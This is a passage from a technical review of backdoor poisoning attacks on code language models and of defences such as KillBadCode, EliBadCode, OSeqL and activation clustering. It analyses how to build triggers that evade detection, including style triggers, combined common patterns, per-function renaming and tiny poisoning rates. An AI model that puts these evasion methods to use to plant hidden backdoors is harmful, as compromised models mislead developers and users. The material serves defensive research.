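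The detector also misses different functions depending on which model's representations it uses. At a 5% poisoning rate with CodeBERT, the poisoned samples it missed averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those it caught. With CodeT5, the missed samples were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59. Function length evidently affects the scores, so a dataset's mix of long and short functions could change the detection rate.

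The poisoning rate could widen or narrow the gap between any two tests. The effect of the target is harder to judge because none of these studies varied only the target. A longer or more unusual target might require names that make a function less like clean code. If the target is one of two labels, the detector has a different problem, since about half the clean samples may share that label.

A developer could also easily find the target in the summarising tests by listing the most common descriptions, whatever the trigger looked like. At a 5% poisoning rate, 15,000 of the 300,000 samples have the same description, "This function is to load train data from the disk safely." This check wouldn't work for a label like "not defective", which clean samples also have.

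### Splitting the samples into two groups

Activation clustering looks for groups of samples instead of a single direction. The developer runs every training sample through the model and records the activations, or output values, of the last hidden layer. She compresses each sample's activations to three numbers and uses *k*-means, a clustering algorithm, to split the samples into two groups. If the poisoned samples activate the model differently, they should end up together in a small group.

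Yang and colleagues found in their tests that the smaller group was usually far too large. At a 5% poisoning rate, it contained 36% to 48% of the samples. They concluded that the method was ineffective against all three types of trigger.

Grouping samples by their activations failed as a filter, but the published figures suggest that the activations contained some trace of the poison. For AFRAIDOOR on the summarising task, the smaller group held 48.31% of all samples, and 9.41% of that group was poisoned. Those poisoned samples made up 4.55% of the dataset, or about 91% of all the poisoned samples, whereas a random split would have put 48% of them in that group. For fixed dead code on the same task, all the poisoned samples were in the larger group.

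The clustering therefore kept most of the poisoned samples together, but it grouped them with thousands of clean functions that were similar in other ways. On the naming task, AFRAIDOOR's samples were not concentrated in the smaller group. A developer might do better by using more than two groups, or by clustering the samples separately for each output.

### Which tokens drive the output

The methods above rank whole samples, and a developer may also want to know which part of a sample is the trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) address this with CodeDetector, which they describe in *Poison Attack and Poison Detection on Deep Source Code Processing Models*. It first measures how much each token contributes to the model's output, using a technique called integrated gradients. Starting from a blank input b, the technique moves gradually towards the real input x and adds up the effect of each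 component i along the way:

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + a(x − b))/∂xᵢ da

The contributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the total change in the output. For a model poisoned with `rb`, most of the change towards "not defective" should come from `rb`.

Because a token can make a large contribution for legitimate reasons, CodeDetector inserts the suspicious tokens into other samples and checks whether the model's accuracy drops sharply. A token that matters in one function should have little effect in most others, so errors in almost every sample suggest a planted trigger. The developer then removes the training samples that contain the trigger.

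This test could also flag the natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues found in models trained on clean data. It needs a token that works across many functions, but AFRAIDOOR doesn't have to use one. Each of its names might contribute only part of the effect.

Defences that use attribution can reduce a model's accuracy on clean code. AttDef, a related defence developed for English text, hides the tokens that contribute most to the output in inputs it flags as suspicious. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* tested it on a CodeBERT defect detector with a backdoor triggered by the function name `testo_init`. Attack success fell from 100% to 17.98%, but accuracy on clean code also fell, from 63.07% to 57.62%. On a duplicate-code detector, attack success was still 60.23% with AttDef in place. The paper was promoting a competing method, which may have affected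 the comparison, but it is easy to see why hiding the tokens a model relies on most would reduce its accuracy.

### Removing one line at a time

A developer without access to a model's internals can still test how edits to the input change its output. OSeqL, presented in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, removes one line at a time from a function and records the model's output and its probability. It then looks for a line whose removal has an unusually large effect. OSeqL measures how the suspect model responds to each deletion, whereas ONION measures how predictable the remaining text is.

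One way OSeqL defines "unusual" is with quartiles. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of the probabilities fall, an outlier is any value outside the range

Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

In one example, a flawed C function contains the unused variable `int capacity = 5333;`, and the poisoned model labels the function safe. Only removing that variable gives a value outside the range of 0.000075 to 0.001475. If removing any of several lines gives a value outside the range, OSeqL considers only the lines whose removal reverses the model's decision and picks the one with the largest effect. A person then checks whether that line is dead code.

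Across five models and two tasks, OSeqL had nearly 100% recall and identified the correct line in about 98% of cases. But the test set included only triggered inputs that had changed the model's decision. Removing the trigger from any of them would reverse the decision by definition, so high recall was almost guaranteed.

The false positive rate is more informative. OSeqL flagged about 55% of clean samples in defect detection and 75% in duplicate-code detection. In the C data, 39% of the false alarms were for a line containing a single curly brace, whose removal leaves the code invalid. Ignoring those lines reduced the false positive rate considerably, from 59% to 27% for CodeBERT with the quartile method, but a developer would still have to check more than a quarter of clean inputs by hand. The false alarms also suggest that a model's decision on ordinary code can depend heavily on one line.

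The method is reasonably quick, taking about 3.5 seconds for a defect-detection sample and 6 seconds for a pair of functions in the duplicate-code task. All its tests used single-line dead code as the trigger, and none used AFRAIDOOR or a trigger based on coding style. Removing one line would leave the other occurrences of a renamed variable in place.

### Reconstructing the trigger

EliBadCode, from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, works without a triggered input. It searches for a name that would act as a trigger, a process called trigger inversion, and then trains the model to stop responding to that name. This makes it useful to someone who has downloaded a finished model and has never seen the poisoned data.

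For each possible output y′, EliBadCode looks for a sequence of tokens t that makes the model give that output for many clean functions at once. If s ⊕ t is the function s with t inserted into a name, the search is

choose t to minimise Σ J(θ, s ⊕ t, y′)

where θ and J are the model's weights and loss, as before. A backdoored model should be much easier to push towards the attacker's output than towards any other, so an unusually low loss identifies both the trigger and its target.

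The search may find an adversarial perturbation instead of the planted trigger. EliBadCode reduces this risk by choosing where to test candidate names. In one example, the planted trigger `testo_init` fooled the backdoored model wherever it appeared, whereas an adversarial name worked only in certain positions, such as the first, third and eighth identifiers. EliBadCode therefore hides each identifier in turn, finds the one that affects the model's output least, and tests candidate names there. A name that works even in that position is more likely to be the planted trigger.

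It also excludes tokens that can't form part of a valid name. For CodeBERT and Java, this reduces the vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838 and the number of possible five-token triggers by a factor of about 320. In one test on CodeBERT, attack success remained at 100% unless these tokens were excluded.

Once it has a candidate trigger, EliBadCode drops the tokens that contribute little to its effect. It then adds the remaining tokens to some clean functions, keeps the functions' correct labels, and retrains only the model's last layer. The search uses 30 clean samples per class, and it failed with fewer than 20. The retraining uses far more, equivalent to 10% of the training data.

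Using the reconstructed trigger to remove a BadCode backdoor from defect detectors cut average attack success from 99.76% to 2.64%. The paper reports a 0.01% loss of accuracy, but its table shows an average loss of about 1.2 percentage points. Ordinary retraining on the same amount of clean data left attack success above 90%, so the reconstructed trigger was clearly important.

A clean defect detector mistakenly labels about 28% of functions marked with `rb` "not defective", so an attack success rate of 2.64% is too low. This suggests that EliBadCode has taught the model to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect. That is safer than the original backdoor, but it could cause false alarms on defect-free functions that happen to contain the same token.

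EliBadCode searches for only one trigger, but it also worked against AFRAIDOOR, reducing average attack success from 95.93% to 10.28% for defect detection and from 94.39% to 15.13% for duplicate code. The paper doesn't explain why. AFRAIDOOR's names may all push the model in a similar direction, so unlearning one name that has the same effect would weaken the others.

The EliBadCode defence only partly worked for code search. The AFRAIDOOR backdoor had raised triggered functions from the middle of the search results to about 10% of the way down, and EliBadCode lowered them only to about 25%.

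A developer also needs to know whether a model has a backdoor. In a test on 18 backdoored models and six clean ones, EliBadCode didn't flag any of the clean models. With only six clean models, though, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 39%. Natural backdoors might also cause it to misclassify models.

The paper didn't test triggers based on coding style, which EliBadCode couldn't reconstruct because it searches only for names.

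## Whether a trigger can be both likely and learnable

A trigger should resemble code that programmers often write if it is to get past a likelihood filter. But it also has to predict the attacker's output, and common patterns already appear with many different outputs. If these requirements conflict badly enough, any trigger that works will be unusual enough for a good filter to find.

### Why common patterns make weak triggers

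Take the Devign example again, with 219 poisoned functions and 21,635 clean ones. Suppose that half the clean functions have each label, and that the attacker's pattern is equally common under both. Three levels of prevalence give these counts:

| Prevalence | Clean functions with the pattern | Of those, "not defective" | Share labelled "not defective" after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12,981 | 6,490 | 50.8% |
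| 1% | 216 | 108 | 75.2% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 11 | 95.4% |

A model that predicted "not defective" for every function containing the 60% pattern would be right about the 219 poisoned functions but wrong about nearly 6,500 clean ones, so training would discourage that rule. With the 1% pattern, the same rule would be right about 219 functions and wrong about only 108.

More generally, let ε be the poisoning rate, q the prevalence, and b the share of clean functions with the pattern that already have the attacker's output. After poisoning, that share becomes

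(ε + (1 − ε)·q·b) / (ε + (1 − ε)·q)

If b is one half, the result reaches 90% only when the poisoned functions outnumber the clean functions with the pattern by about four to one. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the pattern can therefore appear in at most about 0.25% of clean functions. This threshold isn't strict, because a neural network also uses the rest of the function and can learn that a pattern matters only in certain contexts.

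### The "get" experiment

In their detection work, Sun and colleagues poisoned a code-search model using the token `get`, which already appears in 61.48% of CodeSearchNet-Python functions. The token kept perplexity low but was much worse than `rb` at moving marked functions up the search results. They attribute the weaker effect to `get` already being associated with many different outputs.

The BadCode paper reports figures for a similar comparison. Sun and colleagues added various tokens to functions that started about halfway down the results, and measured where they ended up for queries containing "file":

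| Kind of token | Average position after poisoning |
|---|---|
| Common with several query words | `get` 52%, `error` 51%, `type` 51%, `name` 43% |
| Chosen at random | `attack` 62%, `id` 47%, `zek` 36%, `eny` 35% |
| Chosen by BadCode | `xt` 27%, `rb` 22%, `ite` 21%, `il` 15% |

The result for `get` is what one would expect from the counts. About 6.2% of the functions had "file" in their descriptions, and the attacker added `get` to all of them. If `get` was originally as common in these functions as in the rest, this would have raised the share of functions containing `get` that had "file" in their descriptions from 6.2% to only 9.7%.

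Counting is less able to explain the results for random tokens. Real code hardly ever contains `zek` or `eny`, so they should have been excellent triggers, yet BadCode's tokens worked much better. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to an existing association between BadCode's tokens and the query word, which random tokens lack. Poisoning with BadCode's tokens therefore strengthens a link that is already in the data, which means that b in the formula starts above its usual level.

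The most effective tokens were therefore uncommon overall but relatively common with the attacker's target. Some of BadCode's advantage also comes from selecting the best-performing tokens after testing them. Its main CodeBERT results use the best of five tokens for each query word, while the average across all 15 tokens is 18%.

### Rarity helps but isn't enough

In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye and colleagues examined this trade-off for coding style. They listed 25 patterns of nine types, such as ways to write a loop or name a variable, and measured how often each occurs in The Stack, a large public collection of source code.

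For two of the patterns, attack success on Devign fell as the pattern became more common in the clean data, averaging less than 50% once it was in 60% of clean samples. Since clean detectors already give the attacker's output for about 30% of triggered inputs, a rate just under 50% could still reflect a weak backdoor. The test is also narrow, because both patterns involved underscores in names.

A separate experiment covers more patterns. The table below combines its success rates on Devign, at a poisoning rate of 1%, with the prevalence figures for C:

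| Pattern | Prevalence in C | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Increment written `i += 1` | 0.44% | 25.00% |
| Arrays with dynamic memory | 0.46% | 84.62% |
| Names starting with an underscore | 1.48% | 97.34% |
| `for(;;)` with the condition inside the loop | 1.71% | 77.36% |
| Increment written `i = i + 1` | 1.73% | 29.39% |
| `while` loops | 14.88% | 43.24% |
| Names like `myName` | 16.41% | 27.08% |
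| Variables defined at first use | 43.68% | 29.68% |

No pattern with a prevalence above 10% succeeded more than 43.24% of the time. Success rates for the rarer patterns ranged from nearly 100% to roughly what a clean model would give. On this dataset, rarity seems necessary for a strong trigger but not sufficient.

`i += 1` may have failed because of how the patterns were defined. It is very rare as a loop increment, but 54.20% of the C samples contain the same operator in other assignments, such as `num += 1`. A model may not easily separate the two uses.

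Ye and colleagues also propose a direct measure of how easily a model learns a trigger. If L₁ is the average loss on poisoned samples after the first pass through the training data and Lₖ is the loss after pass k, their measure is

trigger sensitivity = (L₁ − Lₖ) / L₁

Across 15 triggers, the measure's correlation with attack success was 0.79 for defect detection and 0.84 for duplicate-code detection. The measure helps an attacker choose a trigger, but it doesn't explain why some rare patterns are easy to learn, because it is itself a measure of learning.

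Defining a variable in one statement and initialising it in another succeeded 100% of the time as a trigger for duplicate-code detection, even though the pattern has a prevalence of 88.43%. This seems to contradict the trade-off, but the prevalence figure is for C and the dataset is Java, where the pattern may be much rarer.

The attack also converts every eligible statement in a function, whereas the prevalence figure counts any sample with at least one. This makes little difference in C, where about half the samples contain the opposite pattern, so between 38% and 50% must contain only the separate form, which is still very common. The difference in language is the likelier explanation for the exception, but the question remains unresolved without a prevalence figure for Java.

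The duplicate-code results also need checking because, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the same paper gives the success rate of an `_rb` suffix on this task as 3.90% in one table and 99.65% in another.

### Rare patterns made of ordinary tokens

A pattern can be rare without any single token being very surprising. If a programmer chooses a pattern with probability q, the surprise of that choice is log₂(1/q) bits. For a prevalence of 0.25%, the level at which the earlier count reached 90%, that is about 8.6 bits, or 6 nats. The harmless name in the discussion of ONION had a surprise of 9 nats. A learnable trigger must therefore be somewhat surprising, but it can be less surprising than many names in clean code.

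Style triggers show how a trigger could be both likely and learnable. In a loop that ends with `i++`, the attacker writes `i = i + 1` instead. If 1.73% of programmers made that choice, the `=` would have a surprisal of about 4 nats, and the remaining tokens would be almost certain. A filter that scores individual tokens would find one mildly unusual symbol. The 2-gram test in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* also suggests that style changes can look natural, since only renaming made the code less predictable.

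KillBadCode, which adds up each token's effect over the dataset, would have a different problem because `=`, `+` and `1` all occur in its clean sample. Discarding every function that contains an equals sign would also remove nearly the whole dataset. A filter could pool short sequences of tokens instead, but none of these studies tested that on style triggers.

A token that is rare in the dataset can still be expected in context, as `rb` is in Python code that opens binary files. A likelihood filter that uses context scores the token by how predictable it is in that function, while the model learns the token's association with an output across the whole dataset.

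Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against two attacks that tried to exploit this. One used CodeBERT to pick the combination of BadCode token and variable name with the lowest perplexity. The other blended `rb` with a word that CodeBERT predicted from the surrounding code. Across four tasks, KillBadCode's average recall was 94.93% for the first and 96.48% for the second, with false positive rates of 7.05% and 5.40%.

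These results favour the filter but don't settle the question. The first attack was still limited to the same five tokens, none of which appeared in KillBadCode's clean sample. Both attacks also used CodeBERT to estimate naturalness, and its estimates can differ greatly from those of KillBadCode's 4-gram model. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the more natural triggers still activated a backdoor, so their results don't show whether a more natural trigger is harder to learn.

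### Combining patterns

An attacker can also make a rare trigger by combining several common patterns. If two independent patterns each appear in 10% of functions, only 1% of functions contain both, and each choice carries just 3.3 bits of surprisal. Five independent patterns that each appear in half of all functions would occur together in about 3%, and each would carry only one bit, so no token would stand out.

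The bits of evidence still add up over the function. Five choices of 1 bit each carry the same total as one choice with a probability of 1 in 32. But ONION never adds them up, and a filter that uses the perplexity of the whole function has to detect those few bits among the ordinary variation in the rest of the code.

Ye and colleagues tested pairs of patterns as triggers on Devign. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger succeeded 5.98% of the time with increments written as `++i`, 31.65% with `do-while` loops, and 75.00% with both. At 5%, the pair succeeded slightly less often than `do-while` loops alone (83.33% compared with 84.81%).

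The size of the gain at 1% is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 47.14% for the same pair, and the earlier experiment gives 28.90% for `++i` alone instead of 5.98%. The lower figures may include only functions that the model had classified as defective before the attack, but the paper doesn't specify this.

The model mostly learned one part of the trigger, the `do-while` loop. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on both patterns and then tested it on one at a time, the attack succeeded 44.3% of the time with `do-while` loops alone, almost as often as with the pair in that experiment, and 15.38% of the time with the `++i` form alone.

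Not every rare combination helped. If the two patterns are independent, names like `myName` and the statement `i = i + 1` should appear together in about 0.3% of C samples. As a trigger, that pair succeeded only 15.03% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, barely more than the naming pattern alone. The tests did not include a combination like the five-pattern example, so they don't show whether a model could learn a trigger whose parts are all common.

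### How often style triggers work, and how often detectors find them

With triggers chosen for low prevalence and high sensitivity, Ye and colleagues obtained these success rates on CodeBERT, shown with those of dead code for comparison:

| Task | Style, 1% poisoned | Style, 5% | Style, 10% | Dead code, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate code | 93.72% | 98.86% | 99.45% | 100% |
| Defect detection | 70.46% | 93.17% | 95.50% | 99.78% |
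| Translation | 78.31% | 96.24% | 97.17% | 90.63% |
| Repair | 97.65% | 99.68% | 98.68% | 100% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the style triggers were weaker than dead code on every task, though only slightly for repair. This is some evidence that making a trigger subtler makes it less effective. At 10%, the style triggers succeeded more than 92% of the time on CodeT5 and StarCoder, and between 89.57% and 98.60% of the time when CodeBERT summarised code in four other settings, covering Java, Go, JavaScript and PHP.

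Ye and colleagues then tried to find the poisoned samples with four detectors. Two were activation clustering and spectral signatures. The others were BadActs, which looks for activations outside the range seen in clean samples, and DAN, which measures how far a sample's internal representations are from those of clean ones. With 10% of the data poisoned, the results for style triggers were:

| Detector | CodeT5: recall | CodeT5: false positive rate | StarCoder: recall | StarCoder: false positive rate |
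|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 16.07% | 23.20% | 48.40% | 26.47% |
| Spectral signatures | 19.47% | 4.10% | 30.27% | 3.26% |
| BadActs | 16.93% | 3.94% | 2.40% | 4.68% |
| DAN | 21.07% | 3.73% | 3.47% | 4.63% |

Average recall on the style triggers was 18.39% for CodeT5 and 21.14% for StarCoder, compared with 52% to 64% for dead code and the `_rb` suffix. On StarCoder, BadActs and DAN flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures did better than its recall suggests, because at these rates about half the samples it flagged on StarCoder would be poisoned. It also caught a larger share of the style triggers than of the dead code, where its recall was 23.20%.

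All four detectors examine the model and none uses perplexity, so the study doesn't show that style triggers evade likelihood filters, though that is plausible. It is better evidence against the third position, because these triggers left only a weak trace in the representations where a developer would look for them.

People also found the style triggers harder to spot. Twenty participants with computer science backgrounds worked in two groups of ten, and each group decided by majority vote. If each test had 12 poisoned samples, which fits the published rates, the groups found five and six of those with style triggers, six and eight with the suffix, and 11 and 12 with dead code. More than half of the samples they flagged as having style triggers were clean.

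### Removing the style

A developer who can't find a style trigger may still be able to erase it by rewriting all her data in one style. Ye and colleagues tested this with the `for(;;)` trigger, which moves the loop's condition into the loop body. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 89.09% of the time without a defence. Converting loops to a different `for` format reduced the success rate to 7.15%, and accuracy on clean code rose slightly.

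Other results from the same test are hard to accept. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops should have changed the `for(;;)` trigger, but attack success remained at 88.95%. The paper attributes this to the two patterns being of different types, although `for(;;)` is a `for` loop. At all three poisoning rates, success also stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the rate without the defense. Such close agreement between separately trained models would be surprising, because success for the same trigger at a 1% poisoning rate ranges from 58.56% to 86.32% elsewhere in the paper.

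The last variation conflicts with the trade-off. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the whole dataset in the trigger's own style, attack success rose to 99.23%. It should have collapsed, judging by the counts given earlier, because every clean function with a loop would then contain the trigger. Accuracy on clean code was still 61.75%, so the model wasn't just labelling everything "not defective". Ye and colleagues say that spreading the trigger strengthens the attack, but they found the opposite when they varied prevalence directly.

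Ye and colleagues also had ten language models rewrite 100 poisoned samples for each kind of trigger. On average, the rewriting disrupted 63.45% of the style triggers, 95.1% of the suffixes and 98.6% of the dead code. Llama3-70b disrupted the most style triggers, at 76.67%. In their text, Ye and colleagues instead call a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the most effective, although its 48.17% was the lowest of the ten.

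They don't report attack success after retraining on the rewritten code. Rewriting also leaves the attacker's labels in place.

A developer could choose a standard form for each of the nine types that Ye and colleagues list. This would remove every trigger on the list, and the attacker would have to find a pattern outside it. Ye and colleagues consider enforcing a uniform style impractical, but their tests impose only one pattern at a time.

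### Triggers that nobody planted

The counts were based on the assumption that a common pattern is equally common with every output. Natural backdoors, which are unintended triggers in models trained on clean data, show that this is often false. Chen and colleagues used EliBadCode's search method to look for names that would change a clean model's output. They counted only outputs that changed to the target, so the baseline is zero.

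The strength of these triggers varied greatly by model and task. Triggers that made defective functions look safe succeeded 57.18% of the time on CodeBERT, 73.82% on UniXcoder, a similar model, and only 9.94% on CodeT5. In code search, triggers moved functions to between 24% and 32% of the way down the results. For models that summarise or repair code, success ranged from about 1% to 22%.

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how often each token occurred with the target output and comparing this with the average over all tokens. In code search and summarisation, every trigger examined on CodeBERT contained at least one token more than three standard deviations above the average. Removing that token weakened the trigger much more than removing any other. For example, taking `filename` out of `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` moved the marked functions from 31% to 41% of the way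 down the results. Changing the training settings made little difference in a test on defect detection.

A fairly common token can still make a good trigger if the clean data is already biased in the attacker's favour, which weakens the trade-off. For example, `filename` has a prevalence of 3.66% in the Python data. If 90% of the clean functions containing it already had the attacker's output, poisoning 1% of the dataset would raise that share to 92%. If the share started at 50%, the same poison would raise it to only 61%.

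In one example, renaming `path` to `filename` moved a function containing a hardcoded password-like key from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file". The new name is ordinary, and the model had not been trained on any poisoned data.

But that is a single case. When Chen and colleagues used the five most biased tokens as a trigger, they did only slightly better than with random tokens. The stronger triggers were combinations like `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, which a programmer would be unlikely to write. `TYPE` appears in 10.49% of the Devign samples, but `Token` appears in only two and `Choice` in none. The search made no attempt to keep names natural, and a likelihood filter might well flag such a name. Natural backdoors show that a likely trigger can have some effect, but not that it can work as well as a planted one.

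Natural triggers also limit what cleaning the data can achieve. When there were no poisoned samples to remove, KillBadCode raised the average success of natural triggers on a CodeBERT defect detector from 37.7% to 43.6% and lowered it on UniXcoder from 68.1% to 62.5%. Natural triggers also moved the model's last-layer representations by an average distance of only 2.82, compared with 7.82 for planted triggers. Retraining the model to ignore the triggers found by the search reduced success much further, to 1.9% and 1.2%, but it protects only against triggers that the developer has found.

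### Counting labels instead of measuring surprise

A model learns a trigger from its association with a label, and anyone can detect that association by counting the labels of the functions that contain the trigger. Given how common the `for(;;)` pattern is in C, it would occur in about 370 clean Devign functions. Adding 219 poisoned ones would raise the share labelled "not defective" from 50% to 69%, about nine standard deviations more than chance would explain. For a pattern in 60% of functions, the share would shift by only two standard deviations, but the model would also have trouble learning that trigger.

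This check needs no language model, and testing the 25 patterns in the style study and every pair of them would take only 325 comparisons. It resembles the label check in DetBadCode but tests coding patterns instead of single tokens. The biases that Chen and colleagues found in clean data would cause false alarms, so a skewed pattern would be a reason to inspect the functions, not proof of poisoning. The developer also has to decide which patterns to count, and Ye and colleagues point out that rarely used language features outside their list, such as Python's `for`-`else`, could serve as triggers.

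## Whether pooled detection survives few and varied poisoned samples

Counting labels works only if the attacker repeats a pattern often enough. With 219 poisoned functions in Devign, the share of `for(;;)` functions labelled "not defective" would be about nine standard deviations above chance. With 22, or 0.1% of the dataset, it would be only about one. KillBadCode's totals also depend on repetition.

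An attacker can weaken a pooled detector by poisoning fewer samples or by making the poisoned samples less alike. Both changes may also weaken the backdoor, so pooled detection remains useful only if they stop the backdoor from working before they defeat the detector.

### From 219 samples to 22

Pooling over 219 functions turned an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations into an advantage of about 3. For 22 functions, the advantage is

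0.2 × √22 ≈ 0.9

A harmless token that appears equally often has about a 17% chance of scoring that high, so roughly 870 of 5,000 such tokens would outrank the trigger. To reach the top ten, the trigger would need an advantage of about 2.9 standard deviations, which with 22 samples means an average effect of 0.6 instead of 0.2. Pooling could still find a trigger that stands out fairly well in a single function, but not the faint triggers a developer most needs it to find.

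KillBadCode has a further problem because it ranks tokens by their totals. Suppose a dataset has N functions. The trigger appears in a share ε of them and lowers cross-entropy by a on average when deleted. A harmless token appears in a share q, with an average recorded fall of b. The totals are εNa and qNb, so N cancels and the trigger ranks higher only if

ε·a > q·b

The filter's success therefore depends on the poisoning rate. If the attacker plants a fixed number of samples, every clean function the developer adds makes the trigger harder to find.

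The token scores that Sun and colleagues published give a rough idea of the margin. The trigger `rb` averaged 0.0490, about 41 times the 0.0012 average of the harmless token `name`. If these are averages per appearance, `name` would have a higher total score than `rb` at a 1% poisoning rate only if it appeared in more than 41% of functions. It would need to appear in about 4% of functions at a 0.1% rate, and in less than 0.3% with 20 poisoned samples in 300,000.

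KillBadCode would miss the trigger only if at least ten harmless tokens ranked above it. A developer could inspect more than ten tokens, but Sun and colleagues found that this noticeably raises the false positive rate.

### KillBadCode's stress tests

Sun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% for one attack, a single BadCode token in code-repair data. Recall stayed at 100%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.25% to 6.25%. Pooling should be easiest at poisoning rates this high, so the test is weak evidence of how well detection works against an attacker who poisons 0.1% of the data.

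Another of their tests, which ran the filter on smaller parts of the same dataset, is more informative. The smallest part contained 1,000 functions, and KillBadCode caught every poisoned one. If the attacker had poisoned 1% of them, as in the main experiments, there were only about ten, so ten samples can be enough for a trigger as conspicuous as `rb`. But the totals for harmless tokens also came from only 1,000 functions. By the inequality above, finding ten poisoned functions among 1,000 is about as hard as finding 467 in the full dataset of 46,680, and much easier than finding ten there.

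KillBadCode mostly caught the two attacks designed to look more natural, but they are weak tests of whether it can detect varied triggers. One is limited to five tokens, so it should repeat each of them in many functions. The other blends `rb` with a predicted word and could produce a different word each time, but Sun and colleagues don't report which words it produced.

Changing the tokenizer hurt detection far more. On defect detection, replacing CodeLlama's tokenizer with CodeBERT's cut average recall from 100% to 8.37% and raised the false positive rate from 10.07% to 14.53%. For all five triggers, the filter flagged a larger share of the clean functions than of the poisoned ones, so discarding functions at random would have worked better.

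Sun and colleagues attribute this to CodeBERT's tokenizer splitting code into larger pieces. If it keeps `x_rb` and `count_rb` whole, the poisoned functions no longer share a token, so KillBadCode has nothing to add up across them. This is a good explanation for BadCode but not for fixed dead code, where every poisoned function contains the same statement. The same tokens should recur however the tokenizer splits that statement, yet recall was only 8.31%. The larger pieces may have included many more harmless tokens that were absent from the 4-gram model's training data.

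The test shows how much the results depend on the choice of tokenizer, though it doesn't undermine those obtained with CodeLlama's. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether she has chosen the wrong tokenizer, because KillBadCode returns ten tokens either way. She could run the filter with several tokenizers and read all the lists.

### Triggers that differ in every function

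AFRAIDOOR is a much harder test of variety because it renames variables differently in each function. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* tested KillBadCode against it and against a new attack, STAB, which also tailors names to each function. The tasks were naming and summarising functions on three Python datasets, with 5% of the samples poisoned.

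The paper gives recall and F1, a score that combines recall with precision. Together with the poisoning rate, these imply approximate false positive rates:

| Trigger | Recall, naming | Recall, summarising | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 99.99–100% | 100% | 13–19% |
| Grammatical dead code | 99.99–100% | 100% | 13–20% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 25.40–29.30% | 22.73–26.15% | 13–16% |
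| STAB | 21.25–23.97% | 18.45–20.73% | 12–22% |

On average, KillBadCode flagged AFRAIDOOR's samples about 1.8 times as often as clean ones and did only slightly better than chance against STAB. In two of the six STAB tests, it flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. These rates are approximate because they are inferred from published scores, each of which is an average over several versions of the attack.

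At a 5% poisoning rate, these datasets contained between 2,500 and 10,000 poisoned samples, so a shortage of samples can't explain the low recall. More likely, few of the samples shared a token that the filter could detect. AFRAIDOOR's slightly higher recall fits the paper's claim that its search tends to produce similar names, which would give KillBadCode some shared tokens to pool.

Filtering also did little to stop the attack. When PLBART was the developer's model, STAB succeeded on 77% to 97% of triggered inputs before filtering and 70% to 91% afterwards, depending on the task and dataset. The largest reduction was about 9 percentage points. The same filter reduced the success rate of dead-code triggers to zero.

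An attacker who doesn't know the developer's dataset can still make such specific triggers work, though AFRAIDOOR's succeed somewhat less often. When PLBART learned to name functions from a dataset called Py150, AFRAIDOOR succeeded 76% of the time if the attacker had prepared the triggers on the same dataset, and 63% to 66% if the attacker had used one of two others. STAB succeeded about 77% of the time in all three cases.

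Researchers who propose an attack have an incentive to show that defences fail, but KillBadCode caught nearly all the dead code in the same experiments, so the filter was evidently working. Against AFRAIDOOR, it also had higher recall than ONION, which caught between 4% and 16% of the samples. Neither this paper nor Sun and colleagues tested triggers based on coding style.

### How few samples are enough

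The attacks on which KillBadCode does well use thousands of poisoned samples in the larger datasets. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (also known as *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*), Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. They trained three models to summarise Java functions and counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the attacker's exact sentence, which a clean model would almost never do.

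The triggers were fixed dead code, grammatical dead code, and a comment containing a line of code generated to suit each function. With 10,000 training samples, the attack success rate generally rose from zero to more than 80% as the number of poisoned samples increased from three to nine. The exception was the generated comment on PLBART, which succeeded only 9.4% of the time even with ten poisoned samples.

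Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned samples at 20 and enlarged the dataset. They chose 20 because half the repositories in their source dataset contribute at least that many functions, so an attacker could plant that many through one repository:

| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 samples | CodeT5+, 300,000 samples | CodeT5, 454,451 samples | CodeT5+, 454,451 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
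| Fixed dead code | 82.9% | 61.1% | 2.16% | 2.94% |
| Grammatical dead code | 51.8% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 0.16% |
| Generated comment | Under 2% | 49.4% | 0% | 0.02% |

PLBART never produced the attacker's sentence with datasets of 100,000 to 300,000 samples. The abstract's claim that 20 samples in 454,451 can implant a backdoor is true only in a weak sense, because the highest success rate was 14.1%. The results for 300,000 samples are more worrying, because 20 samples are 0.0067% of that dataset.

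The poisoning rate alone doesn't predict whether the attack succeeds. At a rate of 0.01%, the attack failed with 10,000 training samples, one of them poisoned, but worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with 200,000, 20 of them poisoned. The number of poisoned samples doesn't fully predict success either, because success collapsed between 300,000 and 454,451 training samples even though that number rose.

These results also depend on Wang and colleagues' unusual choice to update the model after every sample. Many developers instead average over a batch of samples before each update, which reduces the influence of any one poisoned sample. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, average success fell from more than 80% with a batch size of one to less than 5% with a batch size of 32. But the larger batches also meant far fewer updates, and PLBART's score on clean code fell from 18.3 to 2.7, so part of the apparent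 protection may come from models that hadn't finished learning.

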